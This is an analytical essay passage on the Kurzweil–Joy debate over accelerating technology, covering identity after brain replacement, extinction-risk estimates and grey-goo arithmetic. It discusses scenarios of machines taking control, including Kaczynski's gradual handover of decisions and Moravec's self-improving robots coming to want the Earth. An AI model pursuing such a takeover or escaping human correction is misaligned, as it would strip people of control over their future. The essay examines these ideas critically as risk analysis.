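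At times Kurzweil wrote as though the law of accelerating returns compelled people to obey it. When Molly suggests that humanity might stop building intelligent machines, he tells her that the law forbids it. She asks since when it has been the law of the land. He then gives better reasons, namely economic competition, the desire for knowledge and the benefits people will want along the way. These are much the same as Vinge's reasons for thinking nobody could stop, and they are just as weak if everyone keeps an agreement to stop.

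### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil thought experts underestimated the future because they took an "intuitive linear" view of it, assuming that change would continue at its recent pace. This mistake is easy to make because a short piece of an exponential curve looks almost straight. He liked to tell a story about a Nobel-winning biologist who said on a panel that self-replicating technology was a hundred years away. In Kurzweil's 2005 lecture, the biologist explains that researchers had solved about 1% of the problem in the past year. Kurzweil agreed with the 1%, but he thought the pace would double every decade, so the remaining work would take about 25 years.

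The same reasoning led to his best-known number, the 2001 essay's forecast that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The calculation sets the rate in 2000 at 1, doubles it every ten years, and counts each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade therefore counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years over the century.

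This method applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Using the rate at the start of each decade instead halves the answer. If the rate rises smoothly, which is the most natural reading of the claim, the answer is 10 ÷ ln 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years.

| Rate used for each decade | First decade | Tenth decade | Whole century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at the end | 20 years | 10,240 years | 20,460 years |
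| Smoothly rising rate | about 14 years | about 7,400 years | about 14,800 years |
| Rate at the start | 10 years | 5,120 years | 10,230 years |

Kurzweil seems to have counted each decade at its closing rate. This also gives his figure of 25 years for the biologist's problem, since the first two decades count as 20 and 40 years of progress and half of the third adds another 40. With a smoothly rising rate, a hundred years of progress would take about 30. Kurzweil (2005), in *Kurzweil's Law*, told an audience that the next 90 years would bring 10,000 years' worth of change, and nine decades at closing rates come to 10,220. The published summary of that talk compares the 90 years with the *last* 10,000, a far smaller claim, since by Kurzweil's reckoning the whole twentieth century amounted to only about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

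The choice of method changes the total by a factor of two at most, and even 10,000 years of progress would be enough to make his point. The doubling time matters far more. The century yields about 900 years of progress if the rate doubles every 20 years, and about 660 if it doubles three times and then levels off. In every row of the table, half of the progress comes in the 2090s, the decade that anyone writing in 2000 knew least about.

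So the claim depends on how Kurzweil knew that the rate of progress was doubling every ten years. We can't get that figure from the computer chart, because computing power per dollar was doubling every year. By the rate of progress he meant how fast people introduce and adopt new ways of doing things, and in the lecture he illustrated it with the time inventions took to reach a quarter of Americans. The telephone took half a century and the Web took seven years. Adoption time therefore halved a little under three times between the 1870s and the 1990s, or about once every 40 years. At that pace the twenty-first century would contain about 270 years of progress. Kurzweil would have answered that the acceleration was itself speeding up, so an average over the past is too low for the present. He may be right, but in that case the ten-year figure is a judgement about recent decades that the adoption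 times don't establish.

The lecture also includes a longer chart, on which the gaps between major events shrink steadily from the first cells to the computer. Some people accused Kurzweil of choosing events that fitted. He replied by plotting fourteen lists compiled by others, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and one from the American Museum of Natural History, and they gave much the same line. This answers the charge that he picked the data, but all the lists may still share a bias, because people remember the recent past in more detail and divide it into more events.

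Kurzweil was right that forecasters often forget compounding, and the biologist's estimate is a good example. The 20,000-year figure is best read as an illustration of what compounding would do if it continued for a hundred years, and it adds no evidence that compounding will continue that long.

### Why he expected it to go well

The law of accelerating returns implies faster change, which could just as easily be bad as good. Kurzweil expected it to be good partly because of history. The share of American civilians with jobs had risen from about a third in 1870 to about two thirds in 1998. Output per person had risen at least tenfold after inflation. Life expectancy in North America and north-western Europe had doubled from about 37 years at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and the share of American adults with a high-school diploma had risen from 2% to over 80%. Machines had destroyed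 the livelihoods of the English weavers who became the Luddites, but they had created more and better jobs than they removed.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, used the same history against Joy. He argued that people living two centuries earlier would have thought it mad to keep enough nuclear explosives to destroy all mammals, but that few people in 2000 would have wanted to go back to the short, poor and disease-ridden lives that nearly everyone led before. This is a strong argument against giving up technology in general. It is weaker as a forecast, because improvements in average living conditions are poor evidence that a disaster such as nuclear war won't happen even once.

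Kurzweil also saw a problem in the history of jobs. He described automation as removing the bottom rungs of a ladder of skills and adding new ones at the top, which is why spending on education kept rising. Eventually, he thought, the new rungs would be too high for any unaided human, however well educated, and people would have to merge with their machines. In the past, displaced workers or their children had found better work. Beyond a certain point, that pattern would continue only for people who agreed to merge.

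Kurzweil expected the merger of humans and machines to be gradual and mostly welcome. It had already begun in medicine, where surgeons were implanting electrodes that let patients frozen by Parkinson's disease get up and walk. Cochlear implants turned sound into signals for the nerves, and about one in ten of the deaf people who had them could hold a conversation on an ordinary telephone. He expected that healthy people would later want better memories or sharper sight. Each step would be attractive in itself, and he could see no obvious place to stop until people had replaced most of their brains and bodies.

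Kurzweil expected people to build intelligent machines, largely by copying the human brain, and to educate them on human books. He therefore did not think of them as outside rivals, and told Molly that this was "not an alien invasion". His 2001 essay adds that people who stay biological will experience superhuman minds as "transcendent servants", which will use a trivial part of their powers to look after them. Vinge's best case was almost the same, but he had also described a worst case in equal detail.

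A mind copied from people would probably start with concerns something like theirs, which is a reason for some hope. But Kurzweil wrote that machines would have values and emotions that were not necessarily the same as ours. He also thought that *Homo sapiens* had probably displaced the Neanderthals, who were close relatives, and that the more technologically advanced group usually wins. He remarked that this might not bode well for people once machines were ahead. Gradual merger is supposed to avoid the problem by making people part of the more advanced group, but whether it does depends largely on whether the people who merge survive the process.

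Another of Kurzweil's reasons, which no statistics could support, was that he regarded the growth of knowledge and of the mind as a spiritual quest. When Molly asks whether he would risk the survival of the human race for it, he answers, "Yeah, basically". He thought the potential gains were worth the danger, but admitted that this was a belief he could not easily demonstrate.

### The dangers he admitted

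Kurzweil described some of those dangers vividly. Like Drexler's assemblers, the tiny robots he envisioned would have to copy themselves to be affordable. An error in the instruction to stop copying could leave the world with robots that consumed anything containing carbon, including living things. People might release other tiny machines to destroy them, but these would have to multiply just as quickly, and the battle could also do a lot of damage.

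Kurzweil tried to reassure readers by pointing out that engineers can write extremely reliable software when lives depend on it, as in hospital equipment and aircraft. He added that no nuclear weapon had ever exploded by mistake and that serious releases from nuclear plants had been rare. The last example is a bad one, because he called Chernobyl a near meltdown when the reactor had in fact exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. He conceded that the passage was not entirely convincing and that his own programs sometimes crashed.

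He considered deliberate attacks a greater danger than accidents. An attacker could program the robots to multiply only in a chosen area, so he would not have to be suicidal to use them. Kurzweil judged nanotechnology far more dangerous than nuclear weapons because it could replicate itself, whereas nuclear weapons do most of their damage in one place. In his chapter on 2009, he names biologically engineered weapons as the greatest threat to American national security. He also expected some people to resist the new machines violently, as Kaczynski had done.

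These admissions make an exception to his law. He wrote that evolution recovers from catastrophes, as it did after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, unless something wipes out the entire process. But that recovery took place without the dinosaurs. Technological progress could likewise survive a disaster without the people who began it, and the law would still hold.

### Would the person survive the merger?

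Kurzweil examined the merger through the story of a man called Jack. Jack gets a cochlear implant, then circuits that help him recognise speech, then others that sharpen his vision and restore his memory. His friends notice the improvements but have no doubt that he is the same man. Eventually he replaces his whole brain with electronics. If he was still Jack after every small step, he ought to still be Jack at the end.

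But Jack could also do it all at once, by having a scanner record his brain and load the result into a new one. If the scan does no harm, the original Jack gets up and goes home, perhaps without ever learning that the copy exists. The copy remembers Jack's childhood and believes that it walked into the scanner. If somebody then destroys the original Jack, it looks very much like murder. Kurzweil could see no real difference between this and a scan that destroys Jack's brain as it reads it.

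In favour of survival, Kurzweil pointed out that the atoms in a brain are constantly replaced, so a person cannot be a particular collection of atoms. He compared a person to the pattern water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream, which stays much the same while the water changes. On this view, whoever has Jack's pattern is Jack. But Kurzweil acknowledged that the original Jack might reject this argument if he were about to be disposed of after his pattern had been copied into a machine.

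Kurzweil left open whether a copy of a person is that person. He gave strong arguments on both sides and told Molly that there was "a little glitch" which he was sure someone would work out. Elsewhere in the book he wrote as though someone already had, promising that people would become software and could live forever by making backups often enough. A backup is a copy, so the promise holds only if the copy is the same person. Otherwise the person would still die, though the copy would comfort their friends.

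Gradual replacement seems safer because it leaves only one Jack, but it could still produce a second if the clinic kept every piece it took out and later assembled them into a working brain. The original Jack would apparently be back, and the man with the electronic brain would be in the position of the copy. Philosophers have long discussed the same puzzle about a ship whose owner replaces it plank by plank. Under Kurzweil's pattern theory, both men can count as Jack, but they would then live different lives, which one person cannot do. Gradual replacement may well preserve something important, such as an unbroken stream of experience. If so, continuity matters, and a backup that preserves only the pattern would not be enough for a person to survive.

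Searle's objection, which started the argument in the bar, also applies to the gradual route. He had argued since 1980 that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he has no idea what any of them mean, and Searle thought a computer was in the same position. Searle regarded the brain as a kind of machine, so his published argument allowed for conscious machines, but not for making a machine conscious just by running the right program. If he was right, Jack's electronic replacement could talk, joke and insist that it was conscious while experiencing nothing. In the gradual version, Jack's experience might fade as the circuits took over, without his friends seeing any change.

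Kurzweil answered that no experiment could prove whether anything was conscious. People judge whether others are conscious by their behaviour, and machines modelled on human brains would behave so convincingly that people would believe them. This may be a good prediction, but it does not answer Searle, who was asking whether the belief would be true. Kurzweil could not reply that consciousness is just the right kind of behaviour or processing, because he rejected that view. He wrote that even a complete account of how the brain handles colour would leave out his own experience of red. If such an account leaves something out, a convincing machine might lack it. He acknowledged this when he said that passing the Turing test would not scientifically demonstrate consciousness.

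Joy raised a different objection in his *Wired* essay. He doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would still be themselves, or even human. He thought a robot's existence would probably not be like a human one in any sense we understand, that robots would not be our children, and that humanity might well be lost in the process. His objection does not depend on Searle being right about consciousness, because even if every machine in 2099 has a rich inner life, it might care about nothing that people now care about.

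Kurzweil's fullest reply is in the 2001 essay. He wrote that most intelligence will eventually be nonbiological but will derive from biological designs. He argued that civilisation was already a combination of humans and machines, and that it would remain human, in many ways "more exemplary of what we regard as human" than before, though the meaning of "human" would move beyond its biological origins. This is reasonable up to a point, since a person with an artificial hip or a cochlear implant is plainly human, and nobody thinks being human depends on having slow neurons. But if the meaning of "human" can change along with the machines, civilisation will count as human whatever happens to it, and Joy's fear could come true without making Kurzweil's statement false. To answer Joy, he would have had to name the human traits that must survive and explain why minds that could rewrite themselves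 would choose to keep them.

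## How did Joy reach alarm from the same forecasts?

Joy's fear of losing humanity through merger would apply even if everything went as Kurzweil hoped, but most of his *Wired* essay is about things going wrong. It is a long, personal piece that wanders through his grandmother's views on antibiotics and the television of his childhood, and the argument comes in fragments. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

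1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots will all become very powerful within a few decades.
2. Their products can copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake or attack can spread far beyond the place where it began.
3. Making them takes knowledge, but no rare materials or large plants.
4. Small groups and even individuals will therefore be able to do harm on a scale that once required a state.
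5. Companies all over the world are developing these technologies for profit, and nobody is in charge.
6. Engineers overrate their ability to control complex systems.
7. Human extinction is therefore a real risk.

Kurzweil accepted much of this. He was more hopeful about control, and he thought the benefits were worth the danger.

### Premises borrowed from optimists

Joy took his timetable from people who looked forward to the technologies in it. Kurzweil and Moravec predicted intelligent machines, and Drexler predicted assemblers. Hasslacher's news about molecular electronics then persuaded Joy that chips had thirty years of progress left instead of ten. At the pace he assumed, computers would become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years and a million times as powerful in thirty, so the change raised his forecast by a factor of ten thousand. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*,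 a newspaper preview of one of Joy's lectures, called exponential change his "wake-up call".

Joy's work on microprocessors made him a good judge of hardware. He wrote that the coming computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, and that from there it was only a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself. He did not suggest how to get the software such a robot would need, though Kurzweil had suggested two ways. The step to a robot species is also rather large, since a robot that copies itself needs chip factories and power stations, or people willing to run them for it.

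Kurzweil and Joy barely differed on biology. Kurzweil had already warned that an ordinary graduate programme in biotechnology would soon have the knowledge and equipment to create a self-replicating germ. He kept to these premises, telling *Fortune* in 2017 that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI were all potentially existential risks, though he thought history showed technology helping people more than it hurt them. In his endorsement of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Joy described the book as a clear call for continuing dialogue about the dangers.

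### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy thought self-replication would make knowledge-enabled mass destruction far worse, because a bomb explodes only once. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from 2000, Joy compared the new dangers to flu, which takes over part of one person's body to copy itself and then spreads to the next person.

He also told Walker why he expected so many people to have access to these technologies. Biologists still had to do laboratory experiments, but they dreamed of doing genetic engineering by computation. As more of the work moved onto computers, he said, the barrier to making things would fall and finally disappear. That is probably an overstatement, because somebody still has to make the DNA, get it working in a cell and grow the result, which takes practice as well as information. But a small laboratory and a few years of training are much easier to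 come by than a uranium enrichment plant, which is enough for Joy's argument.

Access matters because very few people want to commit mass murder. Suppose that one person in a hundred million would release a plague if they could. A group of 500 specialists would almost certainly include no such person, but a population of six billion would include about sixty. Joy thought of *The White Plague*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which a molecular biologist loses his mind after his family is murdered and creates a disease in revenge. He added that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

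Joy told Walker that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result, although his essay's most quoted phrases are about extreme evil and extreme individuals. He compared this with pollution, where each person consumes a reasonable amount and the harm comes from the total. One reasonable company would be enough to cause a disaster if its product copied itself. Unlike a villain, such a company would give the police no reason to investigate it.

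Joy cited a paper by David Forrest on why the threat of lawsuits, which usually makes companies careful, would fail to do so with nanotechnology. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere, so if the law made developers liable for all the harm they caused, nobody should in theory develop nanotechnology. Forrest's analysis left government regulation as the only protection, which Joy did not find comforting. Commercial development differs from the atomic bomb project mostly in breadth rather than speed, since the American government needed only about three years to build its first nuclear weapons. Nobody has the authority to cancel the work of thousands of competing companies the way a government can cancel its own project. Joy also pointed out that there is no profit in publicising the dangers.

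### The passage by Kaczynski

The passage that troubled Joy most assumes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. In one of the two cases Kaczynski considered, the machines make all their own decisions, and humanity is at their mercy because nobody can guess how they would behave. Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. He expected this to happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines seizing it.

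In Kaczynski's other case, people keep control, but a tiny elite runs all the large systems. It has better methods of controlling everybody else and no longer needs their work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest of humanity, and a humane one might reduce the birth rate until the others died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would keep everyone healthy and occupied with hobbies, and would treat any dissatisfaction as an illness. Life would have so little purpose that people would have to be altered psychologically or biologically to bear it. He thought they might be happy, but they would be no freer than domestic animals.

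Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One of them gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous and criminally insane. But he also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite was not enough to dismiss the argument, and that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage. Kurzweil's book names the author only after the reader has turned the page, and Joy began showing the passage to friends in the same way. This is a fair test, because people who agreed with the passage before learning who wrote it still have to find a mistake in the reasoning if they want to reject it. They can also accept the reasoning without accepting Kaczynski's conclusion that people should destroy industrial society.

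Joy also took the passage seriously as an engineer, because he read it as a case of unintended consequences, which he had often seen in complicated systems. Doctors overused antibiotics and helped to produce resistant bacteria. Attempts to wipe out malarial mosquitoes with DDT produced mosquitoes that could survive it. The parts of such systems affect one another, so a change in one part can cause unexpected trouble in another.

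Feral House later quoted Joy in support of Kaczynski's *Technological Slavery*, which it published. The publisher replaced "this single passage" with "[Kaczynski's writing]" and left out the sentence condemning Kaczynski's crimes, so Joy's narrow concession read as something like a recommendation.

The argument about drift is the better half of the passage because it requires neither an accident nor malice. Its weakness is that depending on machines is different from being controlled by them. Kurzweil had observed that few people would have noticed if every computer had stopped in 1960, whereas by 1999 society would have ground to a halt. But the computers of 1999 did not rule anyone. People cannot safely switch off the electricity grid either, though they can still repair it and change the rules for running it. Machines would be in control only if people could no longer understand or correct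 the machines' decisions. Kaczynski expected this to happen because the decisions would keep getting more complex. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will build the machines.

The case of the elite assumes that people lose their political power when nobody needs their work. This is partly right, since rulers who need workers and soldiers have to bargain with them. But retired people in rich democracies have a great deal of political power, though hardly anyone needs their work. Kaczynski did not discuss whether voters could keep shared control of the machines.

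### Robots as competitors and as children

Joy found surprising support for Kaczynski in Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When a land bridge joined the Americas, northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up prices until humans could not afford to live.

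The economic argument is stronger than it may look. A person can usually find some useful work even beside a machine that is better at everything, but nothing guarantees that the wage will buy food once robots are bidding for the land. However, the comparison with marsupials ignores the fact that people who own robots would profit from them. Moravec allowed for something like this when he wrote that governments could tax the robots' output and support humanity in style, perhaps for a long while. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his web page for the book, advertised his arrangements for a comfortable life in a fully automated economy. Joy quoted the part about taxes but still called the whole scenario a textbook dystopia.

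Moravec had happily explained all this to the same magazine in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt. Platt reported in *Superhumanism* that Moravec expected robots to do every job better than people by about 2040. Moravec also expected laws built into the robot companies to make them pay taxes, and other companies to suppress any that broke the rules. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable, and said that crafting the laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

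Moravec also described how machines would take over. A company goes bankrupt and leaves an automated research station unsupervised in space. Its machines compete, improve themselves and use up all the local material, until they begin to want the Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". Vinge told Platt that Moravec put the other technological optimists to shame, and quickly added that he meant this as praise.

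Moravec could accept this calmly because he regarded the robots as descendants. The Futurist (1999) quoted him as calling them children of our minds, who would share our goals and values. He told Platt that they would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct. But parents die whether or not they have children, whereas Moravec's robots would take over the planet while humans were still living on it. The philosopher John Leslie raised another objection. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, noted that several AI researchers thought it might be good if computers replaced everyone, and answered that it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious and have lives worth living. Moravec answered doubts of this kind by asking how anyone could prove that a robot was *not* conscious, which is a good reason to treat robots kindly but a poor reason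 to let them replace us.

When Platt asked about people who did not want any of this, Moravec replied that they would get used to it. Joy's friend Danny Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines, the company behind the 1992 workshop that Vinge described. Joy respected Hillis's knowledge of computing and physical science more than anyone else's, and flew to Los Angeles to have dinner with him. Hillis was used to thinking about the long term, since his foundation was building a clock to run for 10,000 years. He gave Joy almost the same answer as Moravec, saying that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book had already quoted Hillis as saying that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200.

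Hillis was answering a question about merging with machines, so he can't fairly be faulted for ignoring plagues. Gradual change helps if people can notice a mistake and go back. But people can also get used to things that are bad for them, and in Kaczynski's passage the danger comes from a series of small changes that everyone finds convenient. Joy made a similar point about all three technologies, arguing that each advance is sensible by itself but that together they add up to great power and great danger.

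### The odds of survival

Joy reported that Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and that Kurzweil believed humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", though Kurzweil admitted that people had always accused him of optimism. Kurzweil's estimate implies a risk below 50 per cent, which could be well above Leslie's minimum or far below it. Joy was right that neither estimate was encouraging, but they do not show whether Leslie or Kurzweil was more worried.

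Joy also left out the time limit on Leslie's estimate, which covered the next five centuries. Ronald Bracewell's review in Times Higher Education, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), makes that period clear and quotes Leslie putting the chance of survival at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". If the risk were the same in every century, 30 per cent over five centuries would be about 7 per cent in each. Readers of an essay full of dates such as 2030 could easily have imagined a much more urgent danger. Kurzweil's figure, as Joy quoted it, has no time limit.

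Leslie's figure covered more than the danger from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. It also included nuclear war, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway global warming and physics experiments that might destroy the galaxy. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away, while Joy expected the breakthrough to assemblers within twenty years.

The 30 per cent estimate is also less certain than it looks. A month before his book came out, Leslie wrote that he had first put the risk over five centuries at only about 5 per cent, and had raised it to 40 per cent because of Carter's doomsday argument. Joy writes in a footnote that the doomsday argument would raise the 30 per cent further, which is hard to reconcile with Leslie's account, in which most of the estimate comes from that argument.

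Taken at full strength, the argument would have given Leslie a risk of extinction far above 40 per cent. He estimated that about one in ten of the humans born so far were alive in 1996. If humanity died out soon, living then would be fairly ordinary. If it survived for many more centuries, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have been alive in 1996. For someone who reasons as though he were a random member of the human race, living in 1996 is therefore a thousand times more probable if extinction comes soon. A starting risk of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those by a thousand gives 5,000 to 95, or a risk of about 98 per cent. Leslie needed a factor of only about 13 to reach 40 per cent, so he must have discounted the argument heavily.

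*Apocalypse not just now*, a review in the London Review of Books, dismissed the argument as a "probabilistic illusion". Bracewell complained that Leslie had discussed risk assessment at length and then merely told readers what he felt inclined to say, without combining the separate risks. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie wrote that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the five centuries. More recently, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years at one in six, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). That term is broader than extinction and also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

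| Estimate | Risk | Period | Risk per century, if steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, before the doomsday argument | 5% | 500 years | 1% |
| Leslie, after the doomsday argument | 40% | 500 years | 10% |
| Leslie's book | at least 30% | 500 years | at least 7% |
| Kurzweil, as Joy quoted him | below 50% | none given | unknown |
| Ord (existential catastrophe) | 1 in 6 | 100 years | 17% |

These judgements come from people who had thought about the subject, so they are some evidence that the danger was worth taking seriously. They cannot show whether the risk was closer to 5 per cent or 40 per cent.

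### The atomic scientists

Joy's longest example is the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler might get nuclear weapons. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists thought perhaps they should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the United Nations, soon to be formed, would know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy found this reason a bit strange and thought it more likely that the work continued because the project had built up too much momentum, with the first test only about two months away.

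Before that test, the physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, they went ahead after a revised calculation reduced the chance of destroying the world to three in a million. (Edward Teller, whose calculation had started the worry, later ruled the possibility out.) With about 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounted to about 7,000 deaths on average. The chance of a mistake in the calculation was probably higher than three in a million. But the physicists could at least attempt a calculation, which nobody could do for grey goo.

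The most convincing part of Joy's comparison with the atomic bomb is the project's momentum. The original reason for building the bomb had gone, but able people kept working because they were close to success and found the problem fascinating. The physicist Freeman Dyson said that the Americans dropped the bomb because nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no. The same could easily happen in a company, where investors would also be waiting for results.

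The comparison with the bomb works less well in other respects. President Truman could have stopped the bomb because it was a single secret project, but nobody could order every biotechnology company in the world to stop. The physicists also set out to make a weapon, while the companies Joy worried about would be trying to cure diseases and would do harm by accident. Joy acknowledged that 1945 had been simpler, because military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separate and radioactivity was easy to detect. These differences make the lesson of the bomb harder to apply to the new technologies, though they don't make those technologies safer.

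The arms race Joy described had not ended in disaster by 2000, but this is weaker evidence for optimism than it sounds. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, both sides had hydrogen bombs by 1955, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki in 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, there would have been a 58 per cent chance of getting through those 55 years without one.

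Dixon reported that people had compared Joy's essay to Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. The comparison was flattering but didn't quite fit, because Einstein's letter encouraged the American government to support research, while Joy wanted people to stop it.

### From possible to likely

Joy showed that a disaster was conceivable, but he often wrote as though it were probable. He asked at one point what people should do if extinction was "a likely, or even possible" outcome, although the argument was mostly about the difference between likely and possible. In one of the best-known replies to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, while pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Both outcomes had seemed possible, but neither had happened.

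A long chain of reasoning can feel stronger than it is. If five independent premises each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. But Joy also described three technologies, any one of which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27 per cent. Joy's argument is partly a chain of premises and partly a set of separate dangers. Moravec's robots, for example, could displace humanity without small groups or terrorists, so a reader can reject Joy's claims about those groups and still worry about the robots.

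Mass death is also a long way from extinction. Leslie cited as a warning the disease myxomatosis, which killed all but two of every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. Rabbits are still plentiful there. An equally deadly disease that infected all six billion people alive in 2000 would leave twelve million survivors. It would be by far the worst event in history and would quite possibly end industrial civilisation, but it would not be extinction. Joy also repeated Kurzweil's warning about nanotechnology that strikes only a chosen area, and added that it could single out a genetically distinct group. Such targeting makes an attack more likely, because more people would be willing to carry it out, but a weapon that worked as designed would spare most of humanity.

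Joy asserted that it is far easier to create destructive uses for nanotechnology than constructive ones, "as with nuclear technology". The nuclear case is less clear than he suggested. Physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb, although useful power stations took longer. His general point is more persuasive for medicine, where a drug is harder to make than a poison because it has to cure the patient without harming the rest of the body. Even so, a germ that threatens everyone would be difficult to design, because it must be deadly, spread easily and keep infecting people after they start hiding from it.

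Joy gave Walker a related reason, that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to stop every attack. Defending against all viruses would take something like a perfect immune system, able to deal with even unknown threats. This is true if the aim is to prevent all harm, but preventing extinction is easier, because a defence that fails in many places can still protect some people. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil took some comfort from the relative success of defences against software viruses. Joy had already replied in the essay that a software virus at worst disables machines and networks, while uncontrolled replication in the new fields could do physical damage. People defending computers can also learn from the first victims and restore what they lost, but deaths from a plague could not be reversed.

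Joy's best evidence for his distrust of engineers was his own career. After twenty years of trying to make software reliable, he thought that people tend to overestimate their design abilities. But this experience also gives some reason to doubt that anyone will build the machines he feared, an outcome Vinge had considered. The objection is serious for robots, because a machine would have to work very well to displace humanity. It is weaker for germs, because nature already supplies working ones. Someone who altered a germ would not have to understand all of it, and a mistake might make it more dangerous.

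Even a small chance of human extinction is worth a lot of effort to avoid, so Joy could ask for great caution without showing that extinction was likely. But he also asked people to give up whole lines of research, which would mean losing some of the cures he hoped for. To decide whether that is worth it, people need at least a rough idea of how large the danger is. Joy cites Leslie's and Kurzweil's estimates in his essay but gives none of his own.

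## Could self-replicating machines or organisms do what Joy feared?

Joy's worst case for nanotechnology was grey goo, in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world. He took it from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which warned that artificial "bacteria" could turn the biosphere to dust within days. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, made the first systematic attempt to work out whether this was physically possible, and cited Joy's essay as one reason for doing so. Joy also feared an engineered plague, which is a different problem because germs already copy themselves.

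### The arithmetic of copying

Drexler's replicator is a factory smaller than a living cell. Conveyors bring in molecules, and a stubby arm puts them in place by following instructions on a tape, according to his description, reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). Drexler thought such a machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but he allowed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

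If a machine and all its copies each make a new copy every 1,000 seconds, their number doubles 36 times in ten hours, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. If only the original machine made copies, it would make 36 in that time.

All 69 billion would weigh between one and two milligrams. The population would reach a ton after about 18 hours and, if nothing stopped it, would outweigh the Earth after about 38. Something would stop it, so this calculation is only a guide to the early stages. The fastest bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, which is almost exactly Drexler's pace of one division every 1,000 seconds. At that pace, a single bacterium would have as many descendants as there are bacteria on Earth in a little over a day. In practice, bacteria run out of food or something eats them.

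Drexler's machine floats in a bottle of prepared chemicals. Outdoors, it would have to find, break down and sort its own raw materials and get energy from somewhere. It would also make mistakes. With one misplaced atom per billion, nearly two thirds of the copies would contain at least one error, though many errors might be harmless. Errors would slow the growth a lot but not necessarily end it. If only half the copies worked, there would be about 2 million machines after ten hours, and reaching 69 billion would take about 17 hours.

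### Heat, food and warning time

Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, considered machines designed to eat living things. Living matter is the obvious target because it supplies energy and is about 23% carbon by weight, whereas ordinary rock is 0.03% carbon and contains very little usable energy. He thought the smallest practical machine would have about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. With no other limits, the descendants of one such machine could convert the biosphere in a little over two hours.

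Distance is one limit on how fast self-replicating machines could spread. Machines drifting on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world from a single laboratory, but only about 40 minutes if someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites. Distance therefore gives some protection against an accident but almost none against a well-prepared attack.

Heat is a much tighter limit. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules of waste heat. Too many machines working at once would warm the whole planet, and at temperatures above the boiling point of water, the heat would start to destroy the material they fed on. Freitas calculated that grey goo would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if it warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, roughly the level he thought climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster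 machines would be hotter, which would make them easier to detect and less reliable. A force sensor that gives a false reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature would do so 3% of the time at about 230°C.

The table gives Freitas's minimum times for the last doubling, in which the machines consume the second half of the biosphere.

| Waste heat per kilogram built | If the Earth warms by about 4°C | If the Earth reaches the boiling point of water |
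|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | about 19 months | about 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | about 2 months | about 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | about 6 days | about 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | about 14 hours | about 17 minutes |

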